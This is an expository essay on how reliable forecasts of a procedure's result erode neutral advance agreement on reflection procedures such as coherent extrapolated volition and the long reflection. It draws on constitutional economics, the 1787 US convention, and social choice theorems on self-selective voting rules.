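# How predictable outcomes turn the choice of procedure into a choice of outcome

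## Agreeing on a procedure before its result is known

People who disagree about what to do can often agree on how to decide, partly because neither side knows in advance who will win. Rival parties contest the same election, and opposing litigants go before the same court. Political theorists, economists and philosophers have asked what happens to such agreement when people can predict the result. The question now also comes up in debates about advanced AI. Some writers want humanity to settle its largest moral choices through a long or idealised process of reflection, and a capable enough AI system might predict the outcome of that process.

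A procedure, such as a voting rule or a period of organised deliberation, turns people's views or votes into a decision, which is its outcome. A reflection procedure is meant to find out what people would value after more information, argument and time, on the understanding that they will then act on its conclusions.

### A choice between two procedures

Suppose three groups, A, B and C, must choose a reflection procedure to decide whether humanity should settle other star systems. Group A wants the answer to be X (settle), while B and C want Y (stay). Each group gives ten points to its preferred answer and none to the other. Procedure P is an assembly of citizens, drawn by lot, that hears all sides for ten years. Procedure Q is a panel of philosophers that reports after two years. At first nobody can predict the result of either procedure, so everyone puts the chance of X at one half under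 both.

At those odds, each group expects five points from the outcome whichever procedure is used, so its choice depends only on how the procedures work. P is fairer and more careful, while Q is cheaper. Suppose all three groups weigh these merits and give P three points and Q two, so that they choose P unanimously.

Then a forecaster with an excellent record announces that P will yield X and Q will yield Y.

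| | Group A (wants X) | Groups B and C (want Y) |
|---|---|---|
| P, before the forecast | 8 | 8 |
| Q, before the forecast | 7 | 7 |
| P, after the forecast | 13 | 3 |
| Q, after the forecast | 2 | 12 |

The forecast has not changed the fairness, care or cost of either procedure. B and C still think P is the better procedure, but they now vote for Q, which wins by two groups to one. They have an induced preference, which is a preference between procedures that comes entirely from a preference between the outcomes they expect. Before the forecast, all three groups had given P a neutral advance endorsement, meaning that they accepted it before it ran, for reasons that did not depend on which conclusion it would favour. Group A still backs P and can still cite fairness, but an outsider could not tell from its vote whether it backs P for that reason or because of the outcome it expects.

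The arithmetic has a general form. Let *s* be how much more a group values X than Y (a negative number if it prefers Y), let *p* be the probability that a procedure yields X, and let *m* be the procedure's score on its merits. The group's preference for P over Q is then

*s* (*p*<sub>P</sub> − *p*<sub>Q</sub>) + (*m*<sub>P</sub> − *m*<sub>Q</sub>).

The first term is zero whenever the two probabilities are equal, even if they aren't one half. If X were 90% likely under both procedures, the groups would still compare P and Q on their merits, although B and C might well question running either one. A forecast can also do damage without being certain. With these numbers, B switches to Q once P is more than ten percentage points more likely than Q to yield X. A group that cares only about the result would base its vote on any difference in the odds. But if C's stake in the answer were only half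 a point, C would stay with P even under a certain forecast, and P would win.

### Neutrality, agreement and legitimacy

The groups in the example lost their neutrality and their agreement at the same moment, so the two are easy to confuse. Neutrality is about why people back a procedure, and agreement is about whether they back the same one. If all three groups had wanted X, they would all still have backed P after the forecast, but no one could have shown that their support was neutral. And if there were no forecast, but A valued fairness and B valued thrift, both could judge the procedures neutrally and still disagree.

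Legitimacy is distinct from endorsement and neutrality. A result is legitimate if people who dislike it still have good reason to accept it because of how it came about. Group B could vote for Q, lose, and still consider itself bound by P's result, much as supporters of a losing candidate usually accept an election. Conversely, if A alone had seen the forecast and had drafted P with it in mind, B and C would have endorsed P neutrally but would have a fair complaint on finding out. Anyone who holds that forecasting spoils the choice of procedure therefore has to specify whether it spoils endorsement, neutrality or legitimacy.

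### Coherent extrapolated volition

P and Q are toy examples, but people have proposed reflection procedures for all of humanity. One is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligent AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be and had grown up further together. A volition in this sense differs from a decision. If Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, then his volition is for box B even though he decided on A. The AI would estimate such volitions from detailed models of people's minds and act where they cohere, meaning that many people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly and there is no strong opposition. Where the wishes diverge, it would leave options open. Yudkowsky meant this procedure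 as a starting point, which could itself be rewritten or replaced in line with the extrapolated wishes.

Yudkowsky wanted people to accept the process first, rather than a list of moral principles, because whoever writes the list may get it wrong, and people today may look like barbarians to their descendants. He also thought that programmers have no special right to choose for everyone else, and he wanted to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI's starting point. He tested this last aim by asking what al-Qaeda programmers, if they were skilled and cautious enough to build such a system, would advise an atheist American Jew who was building one. They know he will not follow the Qur'an, so the best they can do is ask him to extrapolate a wiser version of himself and to include the whole world in the extrapolation. He would give them the same advice. Yudkowsky did not know whether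 projects this cautious would still have something to fight over, but he thought that "as long as we didn't know, we could agree not to care."

Yudkowsky also considered what might happen if somebody did know the outcome. The programmers might look at the extrapolated outcome before starting the AI irrevocably, or appoint a "Last Judge" to look at it and answer only yes or no. He thought that safety might require such a check, but it troubled him. An American of 1800 who saw the year 2000 would have recoiled from much of it, and Yudkowsky doubted that the past should have a veto over the future. Looking ahead could also tempt people to interfere. He would want the al-Qaeda team to set up many safeguards around their Last Judge, because he did not want them to discover that everyone ends up an atheist. His rule was that programmers may switch the process off but may not steer it. If the first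 version failed, they might try another, up to about three in all, which he counted as 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of three). He called it gerrymandering if the programmers searched the workable versions for one that suited themselves.

Unlike an assembly or a panel, CEV is itself a forecast. The AI predicts what deliberation would produce, without anyone actually deliberating. Yudkowsky imagined it reporting, for instance, 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on some proposition. Forecasting the result of CEV is therefore very nearly the same as running it, so the ignorance of the result that helps people agree on CEV lasts only until someone does the computation.

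Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, lists early agreement among the proposal's primary purposes. It gives the analogy of two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Millikan puts it at 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams and Nannikan at 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴. Neither wants an AI programmed with the other's figure or with a compromise. They could still agree on an AI that reasons by probability theory and favours simple hypotheses. The article concedes that agreement is easier before the AI has produced an answer, or if nobody hears the answer.

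In the moral version, Alice wants the AI to follow her extrapolated wishes and not Bob's. To persuade Carol, she has to show that her extrapolated wishes are more likely than Bob's to match Carol's. Until someone computes those wishes, she has little evidence of this, and extrapolating everyone's wishes is the obvious compromise. Arbital treats coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as a target for a second advanced AI at the earliest, so Alice, Bob and Carol would be making commitments now that others must honour later. A good forecast of the result in the meantime would give Alice the evidence she lacked.

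Unlike groups A, B and C, each of the two scientists already has an answer and presumably expects the method to confirm it. Yudkowsky's al-Qaeda programmers likewise expect that humanity, on reflection, would accept Islam. So people can agree on a procedure either because they have no forecast of its result or because they hold confident forecasts that contradict one another. A single forecast that everybody trusted would remove both reasons to agree.

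### The long reflection

The long reflection would have people do the thinking themselves. *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), an interview with the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, contains an early statement of the idea. Humanity would first reduce its risk of extinction to almost nothing. It would then spend perhaps ten thousand years working out what is of value, with perhaps ten billion people taking part, before settling the stars or building civilisation to any one plan. MacAskill said that, against a future of billions of years, this is like a person taking a few minutes to think before choosing a career. *Long reflection*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, a site for the effective altruism movement, records proposed lengths from "centuries (or more)" to a million years. It also records the objection that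 humanity could hardly become so secure without first taking many of the irreversible decisions it means to postpone. *For A Deep Reflection*, a recent restatement, suggests that reflection with AI assistance might achieve more in a few years than humans could in a thousand.

MacAskill argued for agreeing on the process first because people with different values have very different pictures of the best future and cannot unite behind any one of them. They might unite behind an intermediate stage that all their value systems count as good, but only if the process has no answer built into it. MacAskill wanted to lock in as little as possible and commit to no single moral methodology. He wanted only changes that look good on almost any view, such as better empirical understanding, more empathy and more time. He also argued from past mistakes. Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious but still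 thought slavery justified, and people today have probably made errors just as deep without noticing.

*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects further remarks by MacAskill and by the philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) brought the idea to a wider public. MacAskill thought it reckless to tell obedient AI systems to find out what is right and then do it. He preferred to have them supply arguments while people kept the judgement, or at most handed it over gradually. Ord proposed that humanity minimise lock-in and take no bold, irreversible step until it is confident of the broad shape of its aim. He wanted the discussion to reach the kind of conclusion that people in a thousand years would still agree with, and not merely reflect who holds power today. The vote on P and Q fell well short of that standard once the forecast arrived. An essay from the research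 organisation Forethought has since proposed the related idea of "viatopia", an intermediate state of society on track for a near-best future, "whatever that might look like".

### What a forecast would have to do

Advocates of CEV and of the long reflection thus rely, at least in part, on nobody knowing where the process leads. The claim to test is that AI systems with superhuman skill at forecasting the conclusions of moral reflection would end that ignorance and make it impossible to endorse a reflection procedure neutrally in advance. This is true only if such forecasts are possible and precise enough to distinguish between procedures, people hear of them and believe them, and people care so much about the outcome that it overrides, or at least biases, their judgment of the procedures themselves. Even then, the loss might be limited to neutrality, or it might extend to agreement or legitimacy.

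Nobody has yet chosen between reflection procedures after seeing a superhuman forecast of their results, so the evidence is indirect. Constitutional theorists have argued that people can agree on rules while a "veil of uncertainty" keeps them from knowing how the rules will affect them in particular. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, includes formal results about groups that vote on their own voting rules knowing the consequences. Economists have modelled bargains that people will strike only while they are unsure of their own future interests, and experimenters have asked people to choose rules with and without knowledge of their position. Political parties choose electoral systems after seeing polls and past results, which is perhaps the closest that ordinary politics comes to choosing between P and Q after the forecast. Measurements of how well AI systems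 predict human judgement provide evidence on the separate question of whether anyone could make the forecast at all.

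## The constitutional argument from uncertainty

The best-known argument that people agree on rules more easily when they cannot foresee the results comes from the economics of constitutions. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked how large a majority a self-interested person would want to require for a group's decisions before knowing what those decisions would be. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they answered by weighing two costs against each other.

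### Two costs of deciding together

The first is the harm a person expects from decisions that others make against their interests, which Buchanan and Tullock called external costs. If any resident of a town could order repairs to their own street and the council spread the bill over all taxpayers, each resident would get most of the benefit of an order and pay little of its cost. Residents would therefore order far too many repairs, at every taxpayer's expense. If two residents had to agree on each order, fewer orders would go against any given taxpayer's wishes, and if three had to agree, fewer still. External costs fall as the number of people who must agree rises, and they reach zero at unanimity, because nobody has to accept a decision they can veto.

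The second cost is the time and effort of reaching agreement. It rises with the number of people who must agree, slowly at first and then steeply. When a proposal needs the support of only some of the group, its backers can replace anyone who asks too much. When nearly everyone must agree, they have no replacements, so each member can hold out for most of the gain. Buchanan and Tullock included failed bargains in this cost and thought it might approach infinity in a large group under a unanimity rule.

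Let *C*(*k*) be a person's external costs when *k* members of the group must agree, and let *D*(*k*) be their decision costs. The person wants the *k* that minimizes *C*(*k*) + *D*(*k*). At that point, requiring one more person's consent would raise decision costs about as much as it would lower external costs. If decision costs were zero, the person would always choose unanimity, as Buchanan and Tullock explain in their next chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*.

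Buchanan and Tullock gave simple majority no special place in this scheme and saw little difference between 51% and 49%. The best rule also varies with the subject. Where a decision could destroy the value of someone's property, external costs stay high until nearly everyone has to agree, so people want something close to a veto. Their example was a change to the permitted use of a plot of land, for which a town may require near-consensus among the neighbouring owners. For ordinary public services, people will accept less protection and quicker decisions. Buchanan and Tullock knew that real cost curves are less regular than the ones they drew, as *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority* (2026) points out, and a bumpy curve may have several low points.

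A made-up example shows how the preferred majority depends on what people know about their own prospects. Let *x* be the share of the group that must agree, and let *q* be the chance that a person opposes what the deciding coalition wants. Suppose external costs are 300*q*(1 − *x*)² and decision costs are 100*x*². Their sum is lowest at *x* = 3*q*/(3*q* + 1). People who expect to oppose half of all decisions therefore prefer a 60% majority. If some of them learn that they will oppose nine decisions in ten, they will prefer 73%, while those who learn that they will oppose only one in ten will prefer 23%.

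So a group that agreed unanimously on 60% splits as soon as its members find out who will usually lose. The likely losers want a higher threshold to protect them, while the likely winners want a lower one. But a higher threshold protects people only against action, so a minority that wants change gains nothing from it. This limit matters in the political scientist Douglas Rae's later defence of simple majority rule.

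### Agreement among people who cannot place themselves

This calculation is for one person, but a constitution has to combine the choices of many. That seems to need a rule for choosing the rule, another for choosing that one, and so on. Buchanan and Tullock avoided this regress by assuming that a constitution needs everyone's consent. Such consent would normally be very hard to get, but they thought uncertainty made it possible. People who cannot tell whether they will be in the winning or losing coalition on a given issue expect to be in each some of the time, so they choose a rule that serves someone whose preferences fall more or less at random over a long series of decisions. Everybody in this position faces much the same problem, like players who settle the rules of a game before anyone knows which rules will help them in a particular round.

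Buchanan and Tullock defended this premise by listing what must be true for a rational person to back a partisan rule instead. The person must foresee what kinds of issue will arise and how the generally efficient rule would settle at least some of them. Some of those outcomes must be worse for the person than they could be, and another rule must exist that would improve them. Buchanan and Tullock granted that these four conditions often hold, but they relied mainly on two more. The person's gain on the foreseen issues must exceed any losses on all the others, which nobody can judge without being almost omniscient about the future, and everyone else must agree to the partisan rule.

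A superhuman forecaster could supply much of the foresight that the fifth condition requires. That condition is even easier to meet when a procedure will settle only one question, as in the choice between P and Q, because there are no other issues to lose on. Only the sixth condition remains. A unanimity requirement would have let Group A stop B and C from adopting Q, but it would also have let B and C stop A from adopting P. Requiring consent blocks partisan rules but doesn't ensure that fair ones are adopted, so after a forecast it may produce only deadlock.

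Buchanan and Tullock thought the argument had little relevance to a society sharply divided into classes or ethnic or religious groups, if people could predict the coalitions and one of them already had the upper hand. Enough movement between groups would make the argument relevant again. They also saw that an agreement need not last. In a later chapter, *The Range and Extent of Collective Action*, they noted that the members of a group could hardly be expected to agree unanimously on the amount of redistribution that a person had thought best at the constitutional stage. People may value a transfer from rich to poor as insurance before they know whether they will be rich, but those who turn out rich only pay for it.

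### General and durable rules

Brennan and Buchanan (1985), in *The Reason of Rules*, argued that people are less certain how a rule will affect them when it is more general and lasts longer. A dairy farmer will probably oppose a cut in the support price for milk, because it would almost certainly cost him money. He might still support a rule that stopped the government from interfering with any price, because its overall effect on him is much harder to work out. Similarly, the longer a balanced-budget rule applies, the harder it is to tell whom it will help.

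Brennan and Buchanan also wrote that people who cannot tell which rules would serve their own interest tend to prefer rules whose results they could accept from any position. Brennan and Buchanan thought that such rules deserve to be called fair. Suppose that a community picked one member at random to decide who goes to prison and for how long. Every citizen would have the same chance of becoming the dictator, but almost everyone would reject the scheme because the possible losses far outweigh the possible gains.

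By this standard, a procedure for settling one question once has a very thin veil. The long reflection does better, since it would take up many questions over a long time, and a group that expected to lose on one might hope to win on another. But the dairy farmer is uncertain largely because he cannot calculate how the general rule would affect his income. Generality and durability make that effect harder to forecast but not impossible, and a forecaster who succeeded could tell him whether to expect a cut or a rise.

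Rules written in general terms may also fail to stay general. Buchanan favoured an amendment to the US constitution, suggested by the economist Friedrich Hayek, that would bar Congress from authorising discriminatory measures of coercion. Young (2023), in *The limits of generality for constitutional design*, replied that judges, legislators and officials would have to interpret those words, and that organised interests would press for readings that suited them. The meanings of words also change over time. To eighteenth-century Americans, "bear arms" had a military sense that later readers largely lost. Such changes make a rule's distant effects harder to foresee, though less so for anyone who can predict who will interpret it. Some legal devices add uncertainty on purpose, for instance by delaying when a rule takes effect.

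### Real uncertainty and imagined ignorance

The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls also argued from uncertainty about one's place in society, Harsanyi for judging societies by the sum of their members' welfare and Rawls for his principles of justice. *The constitution as a utilitarian contract*, a chapter in Dennis Mueller's textbook *Public Choice III*, compares them with Buchanan and Tullock. In Harsanyi and Rawls's thought experiment, the veil of ignorance, people set aside what they know about themselves but keep general facts about how societies work, whereas Buchanan and Tullock's veil of uncertainty consists of what people really do not know.

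The economist Bryan Caplan explained in a reply to readers of his blog series, *Magna Carta Club* (2010), that Buchanan looks for rules from which everyone can expect to benefit given everything they know, including a king who knows he is king. Buchanan's standard example was liability for accidents. People know a great deal about themselves, but not whether they will cause an accident or be the victim of one, so nearly all of them might agree on a sensible rule.

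A forecast can destroy a veil of uncertainty, because that veil is people's inability to forecast. It cannot destroy a veil of ignorance in the same way, because people behind that veil only pretend not to know their own positions. They can hear that P will yield X and still decline to consider whether they belong to Group A.

People who imagine not knowing which group they belong to can still base their choice on the predicted result. Suppose someone reasons as Harsanyi proposed, with an equal chance of belonging to A, B or C. After the forecast, P is worth 13, 3 and 3 points to the three groups, an average of about 6.3, while Q is worth 2, 12 and 12, an average of about 8.7. This person chooses Q because it gives two of the three groups the answer they want. The choice is impartial between the groups, but it is not a neutral advance endorsement, because it depends entirely on the predicted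 conclusion. To be neutral as well, the chooser would have to set aside the forecast along with their own identity.

People who know who they are may also be unable to reason as if they did not. Brennan and Buchanan thought their own approach had an advantage here because it does not ask people to "shift moral gears". Critics of Rawls had also objected that choosers without any identity would all think alike and have nothing to agree about. Brennan and Buchanan rejected this objection because even people with no conflict of interest can make different predictions about how an institution will work.

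### Interests and theories

In *Interests and Theories in Constitutional Choice*, Vanberg and Buchanan (1989) divided a preference for a rule into an interest component (what the person wants) and a theory component (what the person believes the rule will do). Economists usually combine the two into a single preference. Separating them helped Vanberg and Buchanan reconcile social contract and dialogue as ideas of political agreement, since the first deals mainly with conflicting interests and the second mainly with conflicting theories.

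Evidence can settle disputes about theories, at least in principle. Vanberg (2020), in *J. M. Buchanan's contractarian constitutionalism*, described the economist's advice as conditional. It tells people what to do if they want to solve a certain problem, and others can show that the proposed solution would not work. Buchanan and Tullock likewise expected reasonable discussion to narrow disagreements about the costs of different rules. Better theories should therefore make agreement easier. A forecast is a kind of theory, so why would it make agreement harder in the case of P and Q?

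People can forecast how well a procedure works in general, including its cost, whether money can sway it, and how often it corrects factual mistakes. They can also forecast which result it will give in the case at hand. In the formula for the three groups, the general forecast informs the merit scores *m*, and the case forecast supplies the probabilities *p*, which divide the groups because the groups want opposite answers.

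People can often predict how reliable a procedure will be without predicting its result. A doctor may know how often a test is wrong without knowing what the next patient's result will be. Similarly, researchers could run assemblies and panels on a range of other questions and record how much the participants learned, without finding out whether humanity should settle the stars.

Knowing how reliable each procedure is in general can even strengthen agreement between people who are confident of opposite answers. Suppose everyone accepts that procedure P reaches the right answer 80% of the time and procedure Q 60% of the time. Group A is 90% sure that X is right, so it expects P to yield X with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%, compared with 58% for Q. Group B is equally sure of Y, so it calculates the same probabilities for Y. Both groups therefore prefer P, and each expects P to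 yield its own answer. A credible announcement that P will yield X would end this agreement, unless it also persuaded B that X was right.

But the two forecasts are not always separable. If researchers find that ten years of deliberation usually moves citizens towards X by twenty percentage points, anyone with a current opinion poll can work out the likely result of P. The more exact the theory of how a procedure works, the easier it is to predict the result in a particular case. Moral questions add a further difficulty, because there is no agreed list of right answers against which to score a procedure. Group A may judge procedures by how often they reach conclusions that A already believes, and its scores would then partly reflect the outcome it hopes for. People can check a procedure's cost or its resistance to bribery without knowing the answer to the question, but they cannot check its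 moral accuracy that way. The two forecasts are therefore easier to separate when people are judging broad facts about how a procedure operates than when they are judging whether it finds the moral truth.

### What constitution-makers know

This argument assumes that people who write constitutions are uncertain about who will benefit. In his lecture notes *Week 13*, Caplan conceded that this may be true for some rules, but argued that most lock in political advantages that somebody already has. In the US constitution, the Senate gives small states disproportionate influence, and one clause kept the slave trade legal until 1808. The three-fifths compromise, which counted three-fifths of the slave population when allotting seats, reduced the total influence of the South but increased that of Southern whites. Caplan argued that the winners and losers were obvious in advance in each case.

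He added that such clauses are meant to reassure today's winners that they will keep getting their way if political conditions change. On this account, uncertainty does not always make people fair, because drafters who know they are strong now but fear they will be weak later have a reason to entrench themselves while they can.

One of Caplan's readers suggested that a constitution might still benefit everybody as a package, with one clause for X and another for Y. Caplan answered that Buchanan would have found this too much like ordinary legislative bargaining. People who know exactly what each rule will do for them can still reach agreement by trading, but that agreement doesn't come from neutrality.

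Others doubt that the public has much say. Marciano (2011), in *Constitutional Mythologies*, summarises the economist Randall Holcombe's view that real constitutions are coercive and that their provisions help governments stay in power and collect revenue. *Expressive and Instrumental Voting* presents a dilemma in which a small group writing the constitution can see its own interests and set itself up as an oligarchy, but a whole public voting from behind a veil will tend to vote expressively, to voice an attitude rather than to bring about a result. Hiding people's stakes may remove a reason to think carefully about the rule as well as a source of bias.

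Defenders of Buchanan and Tullock can reply that uncertainty comes in degrees, and the record of the 1787 convention that drafted the US constitution gives this reply some support. In *The Political Structure of Constitution Making*, Jillson and Eubanks (1984) used factor analysis, a statistical method, to group the state delegations by how similarly they voted. In the first two weeks, when the delegates debated what kind of government to have, the main division was between states that wanted a strong national government over an extended republic and states that trusted only small republics. Two coalitions accounted for 64% of the variation in 36 votes.

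Then the convention turned to how many seats each state would get, and the coalitions changed. The Carolinas and Georgia had been wary of a powerful national government, but their populations were growing fast, and they joined Massachusetts, Pennsylvania and Virginia in demanding seats in proportion to population in both houses. The smaller states wanted equal votes in at least one house. William Paterson of New Jersey warned that under the large states' plan his state "would be swallowed up". After settling the matter with a compromise, the convention returned in mid-July to the general design of the government, and the earlier coalitions re-formed and lasted into late August.

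Jillson and Eubanks concluded that principle guided the delegates on the general form of government and that interest guided them on rules about representation. The argument from uncertainty would predict roughly this, since it is much easier to see who gains from an allocation of seats than from a separation of powers. However, voting records don't show why delegates voted together. The coalitions that Jillson and Eubanks described as philosophical were also regional, so regional interests could explain them too.

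Later statistical work found that interests mattered more widely. Earlier studies of individual delegates had all relied on the same 16 votes. Heckelman and Dougherty (2007), in *An Economic Interpretation of the Constitutional Convention of 1787 Revisited*, rechecked those data and found that delegates' personal interests did matter, though their constituents' interests mattered less than others had claimed. Pope and Treier (2015), in *Voting for a founding*, modelled a much broader set of votes from the first two months. They found that economic interests had a powerful influence, but that particular interests mattered only on particular dimensions (representation, the design of national institutions, and federalism). This pattern would not appear if a veil of uncertainty had completely hidden how the general design would affect delegates' interests, but it might if the veil had covered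 different delegates on different questions.

The wider literature gives the theory less support. Voigt (2015), in *Veilonomics*, surveyed theoretical, experimental and empirical work on both sorts of veil and judged the central conjectures unsatisfactory in theory and refuted by the evidence. He asked, among other questions, whether thicker veils lead people to choose more redistribution. The claim that they do is bolder than the one made here, which is only that people who can see how a rule will affect them are more likely to choose it for that reason.

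The convention's debate over how to choose the president is a small example of that narrower claim. On 19 July, six states from Connecticut to Virginia, large and small, voted for special electors over election by the legislature. The next day Oliver Ellsworth of Connecticut proposed giving each state between one and three electors according to its population. James Madison of Virginia objected, predicting that nearly every state would in time grow large enough for three, so the scheme would eventually make them all equal. It was now clear that the large states would insist on electors in proportion to population. New Jersey and Delaware, which had just voted for electors, changed sides and helped restore election by the legislature.

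## Formal results on choosing rules when outcomes are known

New Jersey and Delaware changed their votes on how to choose a president once they could see which states a scheme would favour. Social choice theorists have worked out what happens if all voters rank rules only by the results they expect. Their theorems are certain, but apply only to voters and rules that fit the assumptions.

### How disagreement spreads from results to rules

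The basic argument, made by the political scientist William Riker in *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions* (1980), is that people choose their institutions as well as their policies, and those who keep losing under one set of rules will try to change it. Several theorists had already proved that majority voting rarely settles on a stable result. *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics* (Fiorina and Shepsle, 1980) summarised the proofs as showing that majority preferences almost always run in cycles unless something restricts what people want. Riker thought political scientists should therefore study institutions, but he argued that institutions are unstable too. He called them "congealed tastes" and "unstable constants", and he described rules as "just more alternatives in the policy space" in a passage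 reprinted in the blog post *Egypt and Social Choice* (2011).

The choice between reflection procedures can show how a cycle spreads. Suppose groups A, B and C consider a third answer, Z, settling only the nearest few star systems. The forecaster announces that P will still lead to X (settle) and Q to Y (stay), while a third procedure, R, will lead to Z.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
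|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | X | Z | Y |
| Group B | Z | Y | X |
| Group C | Y | X | Z |

Two groups (A and C) prefer X to Z, two (A and B) prefer Z to Y, and two (B and C) prefer Y to X. If the groups care only about the outcome, their votes on procedures form the same cycle: P beats R, R beats Q, and Q beats P. Whichever procedure they adopt, two of the three groups would prefer another.

Many real institutions last much longer than this example suggests. Changing them often takes more than a bare majority, people who try and fail may face reprisals, and the existing rule stays in force until a rival defeats it. Riker thought instability in rules probably takes longer to appear than instability in tastes. Fiorina and Shepsle were less worried than Riker about what cycles meant for political science, but they agreed that losers have strong reasons to upset a settled result. Losers can propose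 new alternatives, change the terms in which people judge the old ones, change the voting rule, or move the decision to another body.

### Can a voting rule choose itself?

Buchanan and Tullock stopped the regress of rules for choosing rules by requiring everyone's consent. In *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems* (2000), the economist Semih Koray considered stopping it with a self-selective rule instead, meaning one that wins when a group uses it to choose among voting rules.

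Koray and Slinko, in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions*, gave an example with 19 voters and four candidates.

| Number of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 4 | a, c, b, d |
| 4 | b, a, c, d |
| 5 | c, a, b, d |
| 6 | d, b, a, c |

Four familiar rules produce four different winners:

- The Borda rule awards points for each place in a voter's ranking (here three for first, two for second and one for third). Candidate a wins with 36 points, three more than b.
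- A Condorcet rule elects any candidate who beats each of the others in a two-way majority vote. That candidate is b, who beats a and c by ten votes to nine and d by thirteen to six.
- Plurality with a runoff sends the two candidates with the most first places, d and c, to a second round, which c wins by thirteen to six.
- Plain plurality elects d, who has six first places.

Suppose the voters know all this and vote on which rule to use. Voters who rank the candidates a, c, b, d will rank the rules Borda, runoff, Condorcet, plurality. Every ballot on the rules matches a ballot on the candidates with the names changed, so each of the four rules selects itself. Since all four pass the test, it doesn't help the group choose among them. Whoever decides how the group will vote on the rules therefore also decides which candidate wins.

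Koray set a harder test, in which a rule must select itself whatever the voters' preferences are and whatever other rules are on the ballot. Voters are indifferent between rules that would elect the same alternative, and the test allows those ties to be broken in favour of the rule being tested. In *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules*, Hermida-Rivera and Kerman (2025) used two cases with five voters and four alternatives to show that neither plurality nor the Borda rule passes.

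| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | x, y, z, w | x, y, z, w | x, y, z, w | y, z, w, x | y, z, w, x |
| Case 2 | x, y, w, z | x, y, z, w | y, w, z, x | z, y, w, x | w, y, z, x |

In case 1, plurality elects x with three first places. The Borda rule, which gives four points for first place down to one for last, elects y by 17 points to x's 14. Voters 1, 2 and 3 prefer x to y, so they prefer plurality, while voters 4 and 5 prefer Borda. If the group uses the Borda rule to choose between the two rules, a first place is worth two points and a second place one. Plurality wins by eight points to seven, so a society that used the Borda rule would vote to replace it with plurality.

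In case 2, plurality again elects x, which has two first places, while the others have one each. The Borda rule elects y with 16 points, against 12 for w and 11 each for x and z. Three of the five voters prefer y to x, so they prefer the Borda rule. This time, a society that used plurality to choose between the two rules would replace plurality with Borda by three votes to two.

The Borda rule selected itself among the 19 voters because each candidate had a rule that would elect it, so voters ranked the rules as they ranked the candidates. In case 1, the rules on the ballot elect only x or y. The Borda rule had elected y partly because voters 4 and 5 ranked x below z and w as well as below y, and y loses that advantage when no rule on the ballot elects z or w.

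### Why only dictatorship passes

The failure in case 1 contains the main idea of the proof. Suppose a rule elects x from a long list of alternatives. Take any losing alternative y and a rival rule that would have elected it. In a vote between the two rules, everyone who prefers x to y backs the original rule, and everyone who prefers y to x backs the rival. To select itself, the original rule must win that vote by its own method of counting. Koray's theorem concerns neutral voting rules, which treat all alternatives alike whatever their labels, so the rule must also elect x when x and y are the only alternatives.

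The winner x must beat every loser in a two-way vote, and the winner from any shorter list must likewise beat every other option on that list. Suppose that removing some of the losers made z win instead of x. Then z would have to beat x in a two-way vote, which contradicts the requirement that x beat z. The winner therefore cannot change when losers drop out, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

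Koray also assumed that the rule is unanimous, meaning that it elects any alternative that everyone ranks first. The rule therefore never elects x if everyone prefers another alternative y. If it did, removing all the other alternatives would not change the winner, so x would win a two-way vote in which everyone ranked y first, contradicting unanimity.

Koray showed that a rule with these properties also generates a social ranking of the alternatives that has the same properties. Kenneth Arrow had proved that with three or more alternatives, and no limits on people's preferences, only a dictatorship can produce such a ranking. So a unanimous and neutral rule selects itself in every case only if it always elects the favourite of one particular voter. A dictatorship selects itself because the dictator has no reason to vote for any other rule. It is also neutral in the technical sense, because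 it treats the alternatives alike even though it ignores all the voters but one. "Neutral" has a different meaning in neutral advance endorsement, which concerns people's reasons for accepting a procedure.

Countries usually choose an electoral system in a two-way vote between keeping the old one and adopting a particular new one. In 2011, for example, 67.9% of British voters chose to keep their plurality system instead of adopting the instant runoff. Hermida-Rivera and Kerman proved that a neutral rule that selects itself against each rival in a two-way vote also selects itself against any finite set of rivals. Passing every two-way vote is therefore no easier for a neutral rule than winning against many rules at once, and dictatorship is again the only unanimous and neutral rule that does so.

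The theorem implies that no democratic voting rule of this kind is guaranteed to survive when people use it to vote on whether to keep it and know what outcome each rule would produce. A society may still keep its rule for a very long time, because its members' preferences happen not to produce a failure or because nobody proposes a rule that could defeat it.

### Choosing a quota before the issue arises

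Koray's voters know everything about each other's preferences. Barbera and Jackson, in *Choosing How to Choose* (2004), studied voters who choose a rule before they know what they will want, which gives the veil of uncertainty a mathematical form. A group of *n* voters will choose between the status quo and a change, and the change passes if at least *s* of them vote for it. The quota *s* is the rule. Voter *i* will turn out to support the change with probability *p*<sub>i</sub>, independently of everybody else. Voters get a utility of 1 if the decision goes their way and 0 if it doesn't, so a voter's expected utility is simply the chance of getting their way:

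*U*<sub>i</sub>(*s*) = *p*<sub>i</sub> × Pr(at least *s* − 1 others support the change) + (1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>) × Pr(at most *s* − 1 others support it).

With three voters who are each equally likely to support or oppose the change, majority rule (*s* = 2) gives each of them a 75% chance of getting their way. The chance falls to 62.5% if the change needs only one vote to pass, or if it needs all three.

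The political scientist Douglas Rae conjectured in 1969 that majority rule always gives the highest total of these expected utilities, and Badger and Curtis proved it in 1972. Barbera and Jackson gave a short proof. Majority rule picks the decision that pleases the most people, whatever their preferences turn out to be, so it also gives the highest total on average. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) states a more general theorem. If some people's chances of getting their way count for more than others', the best rule is a majority vote with correspondingly weighted votes.

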